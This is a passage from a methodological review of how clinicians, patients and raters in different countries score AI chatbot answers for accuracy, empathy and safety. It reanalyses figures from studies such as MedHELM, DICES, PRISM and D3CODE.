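Raters can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked at answers that both clinicians and an automated judge had called incomplete. The clinicians' reasons fully matched the judge's only 24.6% of the time. In one example, a clinician faulted an answer about exercise in pregnancy for not warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge faulted it for not warning about conditions such as pre-eclampsia. A developer who fixed only the problem the judge found would not address the clinician's objection.

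### MedHELM's jury of models

A well-known claim that automated judges agree with clinicians better than clinicians agree with each other comes from MedHELM, a set of medical tests led by Stanford researchers. In *MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) had a jury of three models score 56 outputs for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and 20 clinicians each scored some of the same outputs. The ICC was 0.47 between the models' average and the clinicians' average, and 0.43 between pairs of clinicians. The published version, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), concludes that the jury makes it possible to evaluate models with little clinician time.

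The difference of 0.04 is far too small to support this, because the confidence interval for the jury runs from 0.10 to 0.69. The jury also did better than the clinicians on answers to patients' questions (0.63 against 0.52) but worse on clinical notes (0.31 against 0.46). Bedi and colleagues rescaled each rater's scores to the same average and spread before comparing them, so these figures don't show whether the jury is too strict or too lenient.

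The comparison also favored the jury, because its scores were compared with the clinicians' average, while each clinician's scores were compared with only one colleague's. The 0.43 is the reliability of two clinicians' scores combined, which implies a reliability of about 0.27 for a single clinician. By the same calculation, a clinician compared with the average of two colleagues would have an ICC of about 0.5, slightly higher than the jury's.

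The 0.43 measures how much clinicians agree, whereas the 2.4% that Borgohain and Mariathas report for physicians measures how much they differ in strictness. Borgohain and Mariathas describe the 0.43 as substantially higher, but the two figures aren't comparable. A fairer comparison is between MedHELM's 0.27 for one clinician and the 36% of shared judgement in HealthBench.

Bedi and colleagues ran the same test on BERTScore, a program that measures how similar a text is to a reference answer without assessing whether the medical content is right. It scored 0.44, so by this standard its scores also match clinicians' ratings more closely than the clinicians' ratings match each other.

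## Do lay people judge AI answers as clinicians do?

Most people who ask a chatbot about their health are not clinicians, so researchers have begun to ask patients, caregivers and other lay people to score AI answers too. These raters may differ from clinicians in the average scores they give, in which answers they prefer, and in what they mean by words such as "empathy" and "quality".

Lay people and clinicians can agree in some respects and differ in others. Patients could score AI answers more leniently than doctors but still prefer the same ones, and the two groups could give an answer the same score for unrelated reasons.

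### Cancer patients and oncologists

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, collected 4,257 online exchanges between cancer patients and 17 Chinese oncologists, and had GPT-4 answer the same patients. The patient wanted something explained, such as a scan result ("patient education"), in 2,364 exchanges and help with a treatment decision in the other 1,893.

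Three oncologists and 20 cancer patients then scored both sets of replies, which they saw in random order. Two of the oncologists scored independently, and the third helped them settle disagreements. Two patients scored each exchange.

Empathy was the only quality that both panels scored on the same scale, from 1 to 5. The published counts give these averages:

| Panel | Type of message | Physicians | Chatbot | Chatbot's lead (before rounding) |
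|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncologists | Education | 2.48 | 4.01 | 1.53 |
| Oncologists | Decisions | 3.13 | 3.43 | 0.31 |
| Patients | Education | 3.70 | 3.64 | −0.06 |
| Patients | Decisions | 3.94 | 2.56 | −1.37 |

The oncologists found the chatbot more empathic than the physicians in messages about both education and decisions. The patients slightly preferred the physicians on education and strongly preferred them on decisions. But both groups rated the chatbot's empathy lower relative to the physicians' on decisions than on education, by 1.2 points among the oncologists and 1.3 among the patients.

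Bai and colleagues suggest that the oncologists gave the chatbot credit for its extra reassurance and lifestyle advice, while patients struggled to find the important part of a long reply. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

The patients also rated the replies for completeness and trustworthiness. Their ratings of the physicians' and the chatbot's replies about education did not differ significantly. They rated 88% of the physicians' replies about decisions as at least moderately complete and 93% as at least moderately trustworthy, compared with 65% and 51% of the chatbot's.

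The oncologists found errors in 7.6% of the chatbot's education replies and 4.9% of the physicians'. The figures for decisions were 3.1% and 2.0%. Bai and colleagues report that only the difference on decisions was statistically significant, but their P values don't match their published accuracy counts. A chi-square test on those counts gives P values of about 0.0008 for education and 0.1 for decisions, so the evidence of a difference is much stronger for education.

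This makes it harder to explain the patients' trust as a response to errors. They trusted the chatbot about as much as the physicians on education, where it clearly made more mistakes, and far less on decisions, where the gap in errors was only about one percentage point.

### Whose empathy scores did the meta-analyses pool?

The cancer patients' verdict is unusual. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, pooled 13 studies and found that ChatGPT's written replies scored 0.87 standard deviations higher for empathy than those of health professionals (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). They translate this into a 73% chance that the chatbot's reply seems the more empathic of the two. The conversion assumes that both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread:

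Φ(0.87 / √2) = 0.73

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

None of the raters had asked the questions themselves. At best they were patients standing in for the person who had. Sorting the 13 studies by type of rater gives the following:

| Raters | Studies | Chatbot's lead in each study (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians only | 4 | 0.48, 0.80, 1.44, 1.91 |
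| Patients and clinicians | 3 | 0.23, 1.42, 1.44 |
| Other lay people and clinicians | 3 | −0.99, 0.79, 2.08 |
| Students or trainees | 2 | 0.83, 0.97 |
| Patients only | 1 | 0.15 |

Howcroft and colleagues did not test whether the type of rater mattered, and these figures can't show whether it did. The results overlap, the studies used different questions, and six of the 13 contribute a single figure for a mixed panel. The only study whose raters were all patients found a very small lead, but it tested four questions with the older GPT-3.5.

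It is more informative to look at studies in which both groups scored the same replies, because the questions and the chatbot are then held constant. Four of the pooled studies have separate results:

- On thyroid questions, patients and surgeons both found ChatGPT more empathic than the surgeons who had answered.
- On skin questions, physicians found the dermatologists more empathic. Lay raters leaned the same way, but the difference could have been chance.
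- On lupus questions in Chinese, rheumatologists gave ChatGPT a lead of 0.48 points out of 10 and patients 0.18. In English, the rheumatologists' figure was 0.13 and the patients' was 1.32.
- On general questions from a German website, ChatGPT led by 1.48 points out of 5 among patients and 1.42 among physicians.

The last of the four comparisons comes from *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024). Patients and clinicians clearly favoured opposite sides in the cancer study, but not in any of these four. Patients also do not generally find chatbots cold or incomplete. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses* (2025), patients rated AI answers about weight-loss surgery above physicians' answers for both empathy (4.1 against 3.2) and completeness (4.5 against 3.4).

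A later meta-analysis agrees but adds little new evidence. Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, pooled four studies, found that AI led by 1.02 standard deviations, and observed that clinicians and patients both favoured AI. Three of the four studies were already in the earlier meta-analysis. The comparison of clinicians and patients rests on one study with clinician raters and two with patient raters, and was not tested statistically.

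The pooled figure of 1.02 also looks too high. Howcroft and colleagues put the three shared studies at 1.44, 0.80 and 0.15, and the fourth found almost no difference, so a simple average of the four would be about 0.6. Richter and colleagues may have calculated the individual effects differently.

Clinicians don't share a single view of empathy to compare with the patients' view, either. In *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients* (2026), clinicians scored AI answers to simulated medical questions, and their ICC for empathy and professionalism was −0.175. This shows no sign of a shared standard, though, as with the psychiatrists' negative alpha, it doesn't prove that they held opposite opinions.

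### Choosing between chatbots

Raters can compare chatbots with each other as well as with physicians, and a developer may want to know whether patients and clinicians would choose the same chatbot.

Patients and rheumatologists ranked AI answers similarly in one study. *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases* (Kremer, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) put 80 questions from German patient organisations to three chatbots and Google Search, which returned its AI-written overview. Five rheumatologists and five patients with the relevant disease (20 patients across four diseases) ranked the four answers to each question. Patients ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first 59% of the time and rheumatologists 63%, compared with 25% expected from random ranking. Both groups ranked Google Search last most often (55% and 57%), but these figures include eight questions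 it didn't answer, on which it was automatically ranked last.

Individual raters agreed poorly, with an ICC(2,1) of 0.109 among the rheumatologists and between 0.068 and 0.204 among the patients. As in the diabetes study, one system was still the clear winner when many unreliable scores were combined. The two groups would probably choose the same system, but one patient's ranking of the answers to one question poorly predicts what a rheumatologist, or another patient, would prefer.

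Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, found less overlap between lay and physician judgments. Five physicians and ten lay people scored answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 medical questions from Reddit. The physicians saw clear differences between the models and put ChatGPT first for accuracy and completeness. The lay raters liked all three about equally.

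The physicians scored accuracy, completeness and possible harm, while the lay raters scored trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the advice. The physicians may have noticed differences that the lay raters could not see, but three models can also differ in accuracy and be equally easy to read. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand. This finding needs repeating, because there were only 30 answers per model and many possible correlations. Still, the difficulty is real, since patients may struggle to follow an answer that covers every exception a doctor wants included.

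### The same word for different things

In the cancer study, oncologists judged completeness by whether a reply left out anything clinically significant, while patients judged it by whether the reply dealt with all the questions asked. On treatment decisions, the oncologists rated 98% of the chatbot's replies fully complete, and the patients rated 3% fully complete. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the scales also differed and a reply can contain all the relevant medical information without answering the question.

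Conversely, the two groups' scores can move together even when they rate different qualities. In *Professional Quality and Empathy of Responses Provided by AI and Dentists* (Pfeiffer-Grötz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025), 30 dentists scored the quality of answers to ten dental questions, and 50 patients scored the answers' empathy. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.81. Good answers may also sound caring, or both groups may have been responding to clear, fluent writing.

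Much of the correlation also comes from ChatGPT's higher scores. It averaged 3.50 for quality and 3.23 for empathy, while no group of dentists averaged above 2.21 on either. As in the audiology study, a gap that large can make agreement look high by itself. Dentists and patients would both have to score empathy to show whether they agree about it.

Lay people may not know in advance which qualities of an answer will affect their judgment of it. Huang, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, asked 191 American caregivers what mattered in a chatbot's answer about a child's illness. More than 80% rated the importance of accuracy and credibility as high or very high, and nearly half rated the importance of empathy as low or very low. The caregivers then evaluated GPT-4o's answers 1,146 times in total, scoring eight qualities and their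 overall satisfaction each time.

| Quality | Odds ratio for higher satisfaction, per extra point |
|---|---|
| Usefulness | 2.53 |
| Thoroughness | 2.15 |
| Accuracy | 1.81 |
| Readability and style | 1.75 |
| Credibility | 1.52 |
| Empathy | 1.48 |
| Comprehensiveness | 1.05 (could be chance) |

Usefulness predicted satisfaction best, and empathy mattered almost as much as credibility. Caregivers disagreed about empathy more than about any other quality, because some valued it and others found it artificial or patronising.

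Caregivers may still care about accuracy. They scored how accurate an answer seemed, and most answers seemed accurate, so the study can't show how they would react to one they knew was wrong. The confidence intervals for usefulness (1.95 to 3.27) and accuracy (1.38 to 2.36) also overlap, so it is uncertain which ranks higher. Usefulness is also close in meaning to satisfaction. The safer conclusion is that a lay rater's overall score mixes several qualities, in proportions the rater could not have predicted.

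### Which errors do lay people miss?

Armbruster and colleagues also asked 15 physicians, three in each of five specialties, whether any of ChatGPT's 100 answers contained potentially harmful advice. The physicians flagged 16 answers and gave them an average usefulness score of 3.93, compared with 4.59 for the rest. The 64 patients scored both groups of answers about the same, which Armbruster and colleagues call alarming.

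The finding is weaker than it looks. In 15 of the 16 cases, only one of the three physicians saw any harm, so the patients missed something that two specialists had also missed. The physicians who flagged harm also scored the answers. If one of the three takes two points off an answer, the average falls by 0.67, the entire difference in usefulness. A fairer test would use errors that several physicians had confirmed and exclude those physicians from the scoring.

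Lay people catch some errors. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 pieces of chatbot advice, five of which were wrong.

| Complaint | Thought the wrong advice was accurate | Thought it was inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | 11% | 77% |
| Child with a high fever | 17% | 71% |
| Rash | 22% | 58% |
| Chest pain | 27% | 42% |
| Headache with disturbed vision | 36% | 42% |

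The rest were neutral. People may find it easier to spot bad advice about familiar problems such as heartburn, but each complaint had only one wrong answer, so the wording of those answers could explain the pattern just as well. Denecke and Gabarron decided which advice was wrong without checking with a clinician.

Taken together, the participants rejected 58% of the wrong advice and 14% of the sound advice. That would make them poor safety inspectors for a chatbot that is usually right. If 5% of its answers were wrong, only about 18% of the answers that a lay rater rejected would be wrong ones:

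0.05 × 0.58 / (0.05 × 0.58 + 0.95 × 0.14) = 0.18

Omissions are probably the hardest errors for lay people to notice, because nothing in the text looks wrong. In one of Bai and colleagues' examples, a woman with a history of breast cancer reported persistent back pain, and the chatbot attributed it to her muscles. The answer seems reasonable to a reader who doesn't know that breast cancer can spread to the spine.

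### Two panels, two results

Clinicians are therefore the better judges of whether advice is correct and safe, although they often disagree about which answers fail, as in HealthBench. Their training helps them less in judging whether an answer is clear, because they already know what it explains.

Patients can say whether they understood an answer, whether it dealt with their worry and whether they know what to do next. But they can think they have understood an answer when they haven't, and researchers can test comprehension directly. In a study that Richter and colleagues describe, patients' comprehension scores rose from 5.23 to 7.98 out of 10 when GPT-4 simplified their pathology reports. A patient on a panel is also judging a conversation they didn't take part in.

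Averaging the two panels' scores loses both kinds of information. In the cancer study, an equally weighted average of the oncologists' and patients' empathy scores would put the chatbot ahead by 0.74 points on education and the physicians ahead by 0.53 on decisions. A reader would conclude that the chatbot was more empathic on education and the physicians on decisions, but neither panel found this. The oncologists rated the chatbot higher on both, while the patients favored the physicians in each case.

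The combined result would also depend on how many oncologists and patients were recruited. Weighting the panels by size (three oncologists and 20 patients) would cut the chatbot's lead on education from 0.74 to 0.15.

Averaging the panels' scores is a bigger problem when the panels rate different qualities. A dangerous answer that patients like could get the same average as a safe one that they find cold. Separate scores let a developer reject the first answer because clinicians rated it unsafe, and rewrite the second to make it warmer.

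## Do judgements differ by country and background?

Clinicians and lay people score some answers differently, as their different training would suggest. People in the same role may also score answers differently depending on their country, age, gender or ethnicity, which matters to developers who recruit all their raters in one place.

### Telling a group difference from individual ones

Any two groups of raters will give different average scores. Suppose five raters in India and five in the US score the same chats, and strictness typically varies by 0.6 points between raters within each country. Even if the countries do not differ, the two averages will typically be about 0.4 points apart (0.6 × √(2/5) = 0.38). Adding raters would shrink this gap, but adding chats would not, because the same ten people would be scoring them.

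One way to look for a real group difference is to compare agreement within a group with agreement across groups. If Indian raters share a standard that Americans lack, two Indians will agree more closely than an Indian and an American. A ratio of within-group to cross-group agreement above 1 therefore suggests that the group shares a view.

The other way is to fit a multilevel model, which has separate terms for groups, individuals and items:

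rating = overall average + effects of the rater's groups + the rater's own strictness + the conversation's own level + remainder

Without the term for each rater, the software treats 100 ratings by one woman as if they came from 100 women, so a few strict women can make it look as if women and men in general rate differently.

### Safety ratings from India and the United States

The best-known data of this kind come from Google. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides safety ratings of 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke the chatbot LaMDA into saying something unsafe. LaMDA is now several generations out of date, so the ratings are too old to show how safe current chatbots are. They are still useful for studying raters, because each conversation has at least 60 ratings, while most datasets have three to five per item.

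| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters recruited | 173 (93 in India, 80 in the US) | 123 (all in the US) |
| Removed for poor work | 13 | 19 |
| Ratings per conversation | 60 to 70 | 104 after removals |
| Balanced by | Country and gender | Age, ethnicity and gender |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |

In the smaller set, all 104 remaining raters scored all 350 conversations. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, one for each combination of three age groups and four ethnic groups. They ended up with 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial raters, and almost half of the 104 were from Generation Z.

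A rating counted as "unsafe" if the rater answered yes to any of the safety questions. In the smaller set, 33% of the ratings were unsafe, just over 60% were safe and the rest were unsure. The majority of raters disagreed with Google's safety experts on 34% of the conversations. In most of these (30% of all conversations), the expert rated the conversation unsafe and the majority rated it safe. A majority vote can hide a lot of concern, because a conversation that 45% of raters consider unsafe still counts as safe.

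Some conversations seem to divide raters by ethnicity. In one, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully says it will be there when the user returns. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The history of lynching makes a real difference between the groups plausible, but one example is weak evidence because, with groups this small, chance alone would produce such a gap in about 2% of conversations, or seven out of 350.

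### Which traits predicted "unsafe"?

In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) fitted several multilevel models to all the conversations in both DICES sets at once, covering 252 raters and 101,286 rater-conversation pairs. The models assume that each rater places a conversation on a hidden scale of concern with two cut-offs. The rater answers "safe" below the lower cut-off, "unsure" between the two, and "unsafe" above the upper one. The placement depends on the rater's traits, the rater's own strictness, the conversation, and random error that follows a bell curve.

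The figures that Homan and colleagues publish as odds ratios are not odds ratios. They were calculated by raising e to the power of each coefficient, which gives an odds ratio in a logistic model but not in the probit model used here. For example, the model estimates that unsafe ratings from White raters rose from 7% in the first round of data collection to 13% in the third. The odds ratio for that change is about 2.0, but the published figure is 1.43.

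The coefficients themselves are still usable. Taking the natural logarithm of a published figure gives the gap between two groups on the hidden scale, and individuals with the same traits have a standard deviation of about 0.90 on that scale. From these, it is possible to estimate how often a random member of one group would be readier to say "unsafe" than a random member of another:

Φ(gap / (0.90 × √2))

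As before, Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. For South Asian and White raters, the published figure is 3.08 and the gap is 1.12, which gives 81%. The table shows the same calculation for the other groups, using the model without combinations of traits.

| Comparison | Raters in each group | How often the first is readier to say "unsafe" (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| South Asian and White | 46 and 48 | 81% (73–88%) |
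| Indigenous and White | 10 and 48 | 74% (57–87%) |
| Latine and White | 36 and 48 | 58% (46–69%) |
| Black and White | 30 and 48 | 54% (42–66%) |
| East Asian and White | 24 and 48 | 31% (21–42%) |
| Women and men | 134 and 117 | 57% (49–64%) |
| Generation Z and Generation X or older | 64 and 117 | 67% (63–71%) |

A value of 50% would mean no difference. Compared with White raters, South Asian raters clearly said "unsafe" more often, and East Asian raters clearly said it less often. The differences between women and men, and between White raters and Black or Latine raters, could be due to chance.

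Younger raters were more likely than older ones to say "unsafe", although one passage of the paper mistakenly states the opposite. The interval for age is also suspiciously narrow for a comparison of 64 people with 117, given how much individuals vary. The age groups add up to 254 people, but there were only 252 raters, so the data may list a few people under two ages. If so, the model would treat changes in those people's ratings as effects of age.

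The South Asian result is the closest this analysis comes to a comparison between countries, but it can't separate ethnicity from country, because many of the South Asian raters presumably lived in India and the models have no term for where a rater lived. Aroyo and colleagues concentrate on the American set. The ratings are public, so anyone can compare the countries.

The same problem affects the paper's most dramatic figures. Between the first and third rounds, the estimated chance of an "unsafe" rating rose from 11% to 63% among South Asian raters and from 7% to 13% among White raters. The third round had more harmful content, so Homan and colleagues suggest that raters of colour are more sensitive to it. But they also recruited only in the US for that round, so its South Asian raters may have been quite different from those in the first.

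### Combinations of traits and a group of ten

Homan and colleagues' main conclusion, that ethnicity matters only in combination with other traits, seems to come from misreading the model. Once a model includes combinations, its figure for "South Asian" describes only South Asian raters in the reference categories for the other traits, here men with a degree in the first round. The difference from White raters was small and uncertain for this group but large across all South Asian raters.

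The evidence for particular combinations is mixed:

- **East Asian women** said "unsafe" less often than their ethnicity and gender would separately predict (0.46 in the paper's units, with an interval of 0.22 to 0.91, where 1 means no effect).
- **South Asian women** said it more often than predicted, but the interval includes no effect (1.69, from 0.94 to 3.16).
- **Indigenous raters** reacted more strongly to severe content. Among Indigenous women, the estimated chance of an "unsafe" rating rose from 20% for conversations that experts called benign to 53% for extreme ones. Among White women it rose by 11 percentage points.

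These estimates come from a model with 56 terms for combinations. Only three terms had 95% intervals that excluded the possibility of no effect, about as many as chance alone would produce. The third, a weaker effect of age among East Asian raters, has by far the strongest statistical support, but it depends on the doubtful age data. The model for all the conversations explained 60% of the variance with or without the combinations.

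The Indigenous group had only ten raters and combined American Indians, Native Hawaiians and Indigenous Mexicans. Homan and colleagues report that Indigenous raters without a college education were a "staggering" 3.12 times as likely as White raters to call content unsafe, but the interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71. For a rater who would otherwise call 20% of conversations unsafe, that means anything from 14% to 97%. Thousands of ratings cannot make up for so few people, so the result is best treated as a reason to recruit more Indigenous raters.

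### Twenty-one countries

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), a larger Google study, covers far more countries, but its raters judged social media comments instead of conversations with AI. In the study, 4,309 people in 21 countries rated how offensive English comments were on a scale of 1 to 5. Each person rated about 40 of the 4,554 comments, and each comment had at least three raters from each of eight regions. The researchers then compared agreement within each region with agreement across regions.

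| Region | Agreement within | Agreement across | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.14 | 0.10 | 1.36 |
| North America | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.31 |
| Western Europe | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.22 |
| Arab culture | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.17 |
| Latin America | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.15 |
| Oceania | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.15 |
| Indian cultural sphere | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Sinosphere (China and its neighbours) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

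In six regions, people agreed with each other significantly more than with outsiders. The differences were small in absolute terms, though Davani and colleagues describe the regional variation as substantial. Where agreement within a region was 1.36 times agreement with outsiders, the scores were 0.14 and 0.10, both very low. Two people from the same region disagreed almost as much as two people from different regions. Agreement would probably have been higher on ordinary comments, because the researchers chose half of theirs from comments that had divided earlier raters.

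Davani and colleagues also grouped raters by their answers to a questionnaire about moral values. One of the six groups had a ratio of 1.46, higher than any region's. Another had a ratio of 0.75, which means its members agreed with outsiders more than with each other, despite their similar values.

The paper lists comments on which regional majorities disagreed. For example, majorities in the Arab, Latin American, North American and Oceanian regions found a comment about transgender athletes offensive, while majorities in the other four regions did not. These examples are limited evidence of regional differences, because each regional majority may consist of only three to five people and the list shows the most extreme cases out of thousands.

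### Do people in different countries prefer different chatbots?

Raters can also differ in which chatbot they like. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the replies. The models' rankings differed a good deal between regions. Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa, and PaLM 2 ranked four places lower in the US.

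Those shifts are hard to interpret. When several models are nearly tied, a tiny change in scores can move a model many places in the ranking, and Kirk and colleagues found that samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings. Participants also chose their own topics, so a model could do badly in one region because people there asked harder questions. Kirk and colleagues reduced this problem by using equal numbers of neutral, personal and controversial conversations from each participant. They also found clusters of nearly identical questions, such as whether God exists, on which people still preferred different answers.

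Most newer studies find that people within a country vary widely. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using nationally representative samples and translated questions. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each, some of which expressed opposing values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning. In all five countries, average preferences were near the middle, with individuals spread widely on both sides.

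Some of that spread must be noise, because each person answered only about seven questions on each of the two main value dimensions. The averages of people who chose at random would also cluster near the middle, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on the study's scale from 0 to 1. Checking how well people's choices on half of the questions predicted their choices on the other half would show how much of the variation was stable.

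Age appears to matter with recent chatbots too. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* by Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models in pairs. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

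Ranks also vary by chance, but chance should affect ethnic groups at least as much as age groups, which are larger, so it probably does not explain why age stands out. The three researchers work for Prolific, which recruited the participants and sells access to people selected by traits such as age and ethnicity. The data are public, so others can check the result.

The study provides less evidence about safety. When asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, participants chose a tie 65% of the time, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. Ordinary chats rarely give people a reason to think one model less safe than another. These results support the DICES finding that age matters, but they do not test whether younger people judge the same conversation to be less safe.

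Small differences between countries can still add up. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used answers to an international survey of values from 500 people in India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. A simple statistical model correctly predicted a person's country 89% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. Because the model combined all of a person's answers, it could be this accurate even if people within each country disagreed widely on any one question.

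Agarwal and colleagues also had 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judge chatbot answers, but each person said which answer was more typical of values in their own country. This is a sensible way to test a model adapted to one country, but it does not show whether Indians and Brazilians would score the same answer differently.

### What else differs between countries?

A gap between raters in two countries may have little to do with culture and could instead come from how the raters were recruited. Prolific had too few people in Malaysia and Zimbabwe for Agarwal and colleagues to run their study there. Where a platform has few users, they are probably younger, richer and more educated than the rest of the population. Weighting the results to match a census corrects only for traits that the researchers recorded.

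Pay can also affect who takes part. Agarwal and colleagues paid $8 an hour in all three countries, which is worth much more in India than in Japan. Davani and colleagues instead followed local pay rules, which made the reward more comparable but meant people earned different amounts for the same work.

Language may hide differences between countries or create them. Davani and colleagues accepted only people who reported good English, which in many countries selects those with the most exposure to American and British culture. Raters in North America, Oceania and Western Europe said they did not understand a comment about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in the Sinosphere and sub-Saharan Africa. Americans seem unlikely to understand English comments less well, so raters in the Sinosphere and sub-Saharan Africa may have been more reluctant to admit confusion and guessed instead, which would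 lower agreement in those regions.

Attention checks can also distort a comparison. In DICES, researchers reasonably looked for raters who worked implausibly fast or gave the same answer repeatedly, but they also flagged people who disagreed with others unusually often. Although they inspected each case by hand before removing anyone, the disagreement check is still more likely to flag people from a small group with an unusual view.

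In medicine, differences in local standards can also affect ratings. Advice to have an MRI scan within a week may be sensible in a city with several scanners but useless where the nearest one is a day's travel away. Doctors from the two places could score that advice differently even if they agreed completely about the illness.

None of these datasets had clinicians in different countries score the same AI answers. Google's AMIE study did not either, because it gave Canadian and Indian specialists different cases. A good comparison would have clinicians from two countries score the same answers twice, first by the standards of the patient's country and then by those of their own. Differences between the groups in the first set of scores would suggest that they differ in strictness or medical opinion, while differences that appeared only in the second would suggest that local standards differ.

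### Does background explain much at all?

Many researchers think demographic traits explain little compared with individual differences. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) analysed labels for whether tweets were sexist, with six raters per tweet. Gender, age, ethnicity, education and region together accounted for about 8% of the variance, and the content of the tweet mattered far more.

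That 8% is larger than it sounds, because much of the total variance comes from some tweets being more sexist than others, which no trait of the rater could explain. A fairer measure would be the share of the variation between raters that these traits explain. In HealthBench, by comparison, differences in strictness between physicians, whatever their cause, accounted for 2.4% of the variance.

In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed two sets of ratings of offensive and hateful comments, using models with a term for each rater and each comment. No trait had a clear effect by itself in either set. An earlier analysis of one of the sets had found effects of raters' backgrounds, but it had no term for individual raters. Because each of the 262 raters in that set gave about 50 ratings, the earlier analysis probably overstated its certainty.

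Some traits did matter for particular comments. For instance, older raters reacted more strongly to hateful words than younger raters did. Maurer and colleagues used a method that pushes small, uncertain effects towards zero. This is sensible when testing thousands of possible effects, but it can hide small effects that are real.

Other work suggests the same. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which traits such as age, gender, income and politics explained only a limited part of the variation between raters. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) notes that two studies found demographics helped to predict ratings, but never tested whether knowing which individual gave each rating would have helped as much.

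The DICES figures suggest that both sides are partly right. A rater's gender tells us almost nothing about how strict they are, since a random woman would be stricter than a random man only 57% of the time. But group differences remain in a large panel's average even after individual differences average out. Between two panels of 50 raters, chance alone would typically produce a gap of 0.18 in average strictness on the hidden scale. The estimated gap between women and men is 0.22, so it could easily go unnoticed. The gap between South Asian and White raters is 1.12, which would change the result of a safety test whatever its cause.

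## How much depends on the person who talks to the AI?

Most of the evidence so far comes from people who scored existing answers or conversations. In DICES, for example, more than a hundred raters scored the same 350 chats, but their scores can't show how the chatbot would have replied to a different user.

Likewise, if ten doctors agreed that the advice in the headache chat was safe, we still wouldn't know whether the AI would give safe advice to another woman who didn't mention her stiff neck.

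### Four participants and any number of raters

In an invented example, four people each bring 50 problems to an assistant, and raters who never make mistakes decide whether each conversation succeeded. The participants succeed 90%, 80%, 40% and 30% of the time, an average of 60%. Their distances from the average are 30, 20, 20 and 30 points, so the standard deviation between participants is

√[(30² + 20² + 20² + 30²) / 3] = 29 points

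The average for four random participants will typically differ from the average for everyone who might use the assistant by about 15 points, which is the standard error (29 / √4).

Extra raters can't reduce this error, because the raters already agree about every conversation. Giving each participant more problems would hardly help either, since it would only measure the same four people more precisely. With 16 participants and the same spread, the standard error would fall to about 7 points. A researcher who treated the 200 conversations as independent would calculate a standard error of 3.5 points, less than a quarter of the correct figure.

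If the same four people tried two assistants, differences in their general skill would mostly cancel out when the assistants were compared, as differences in rater strictness do. But some people may do well only with an assistant that asks them questions, and that kind of difference would still affect the comparison.

### Ten doctors playing patients

Google's AI co-clinician talks to patients on a video call and can ask them to move or point to where it hurts. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) compared it with three primary care doctors, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime and a simpler version of the co-clinician. Ten resident physicians played the patients in 20 scenarios, each of which was run once with a doctor and once with each of the three AI systems. A second resident repeated ten of the scenarios, for a total of 120 encounters.

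For the repeated scenarios, Shah and colleagues checked whether the doctors, the AI co-clinician and GPT-Realtime ranked in the same order with both residents. They measured this with Kendall's tau-b, where 1 means identical rankings.

| Rubric | What the resident scored | Tau-b |
|---|---|---|
| Case-specific | Total score | 0.915 |
| Case-specific | History taking | 0.878 |
| Case-specific | Triage (lowest in this rubric) | 0.545 |
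| General | Asking about family history | 0.862 |
| General | Empathy | 0.438 |
| General | Explaining clearly | 0.144 |
| General | Addressing the patient's concerns | −0.063 |

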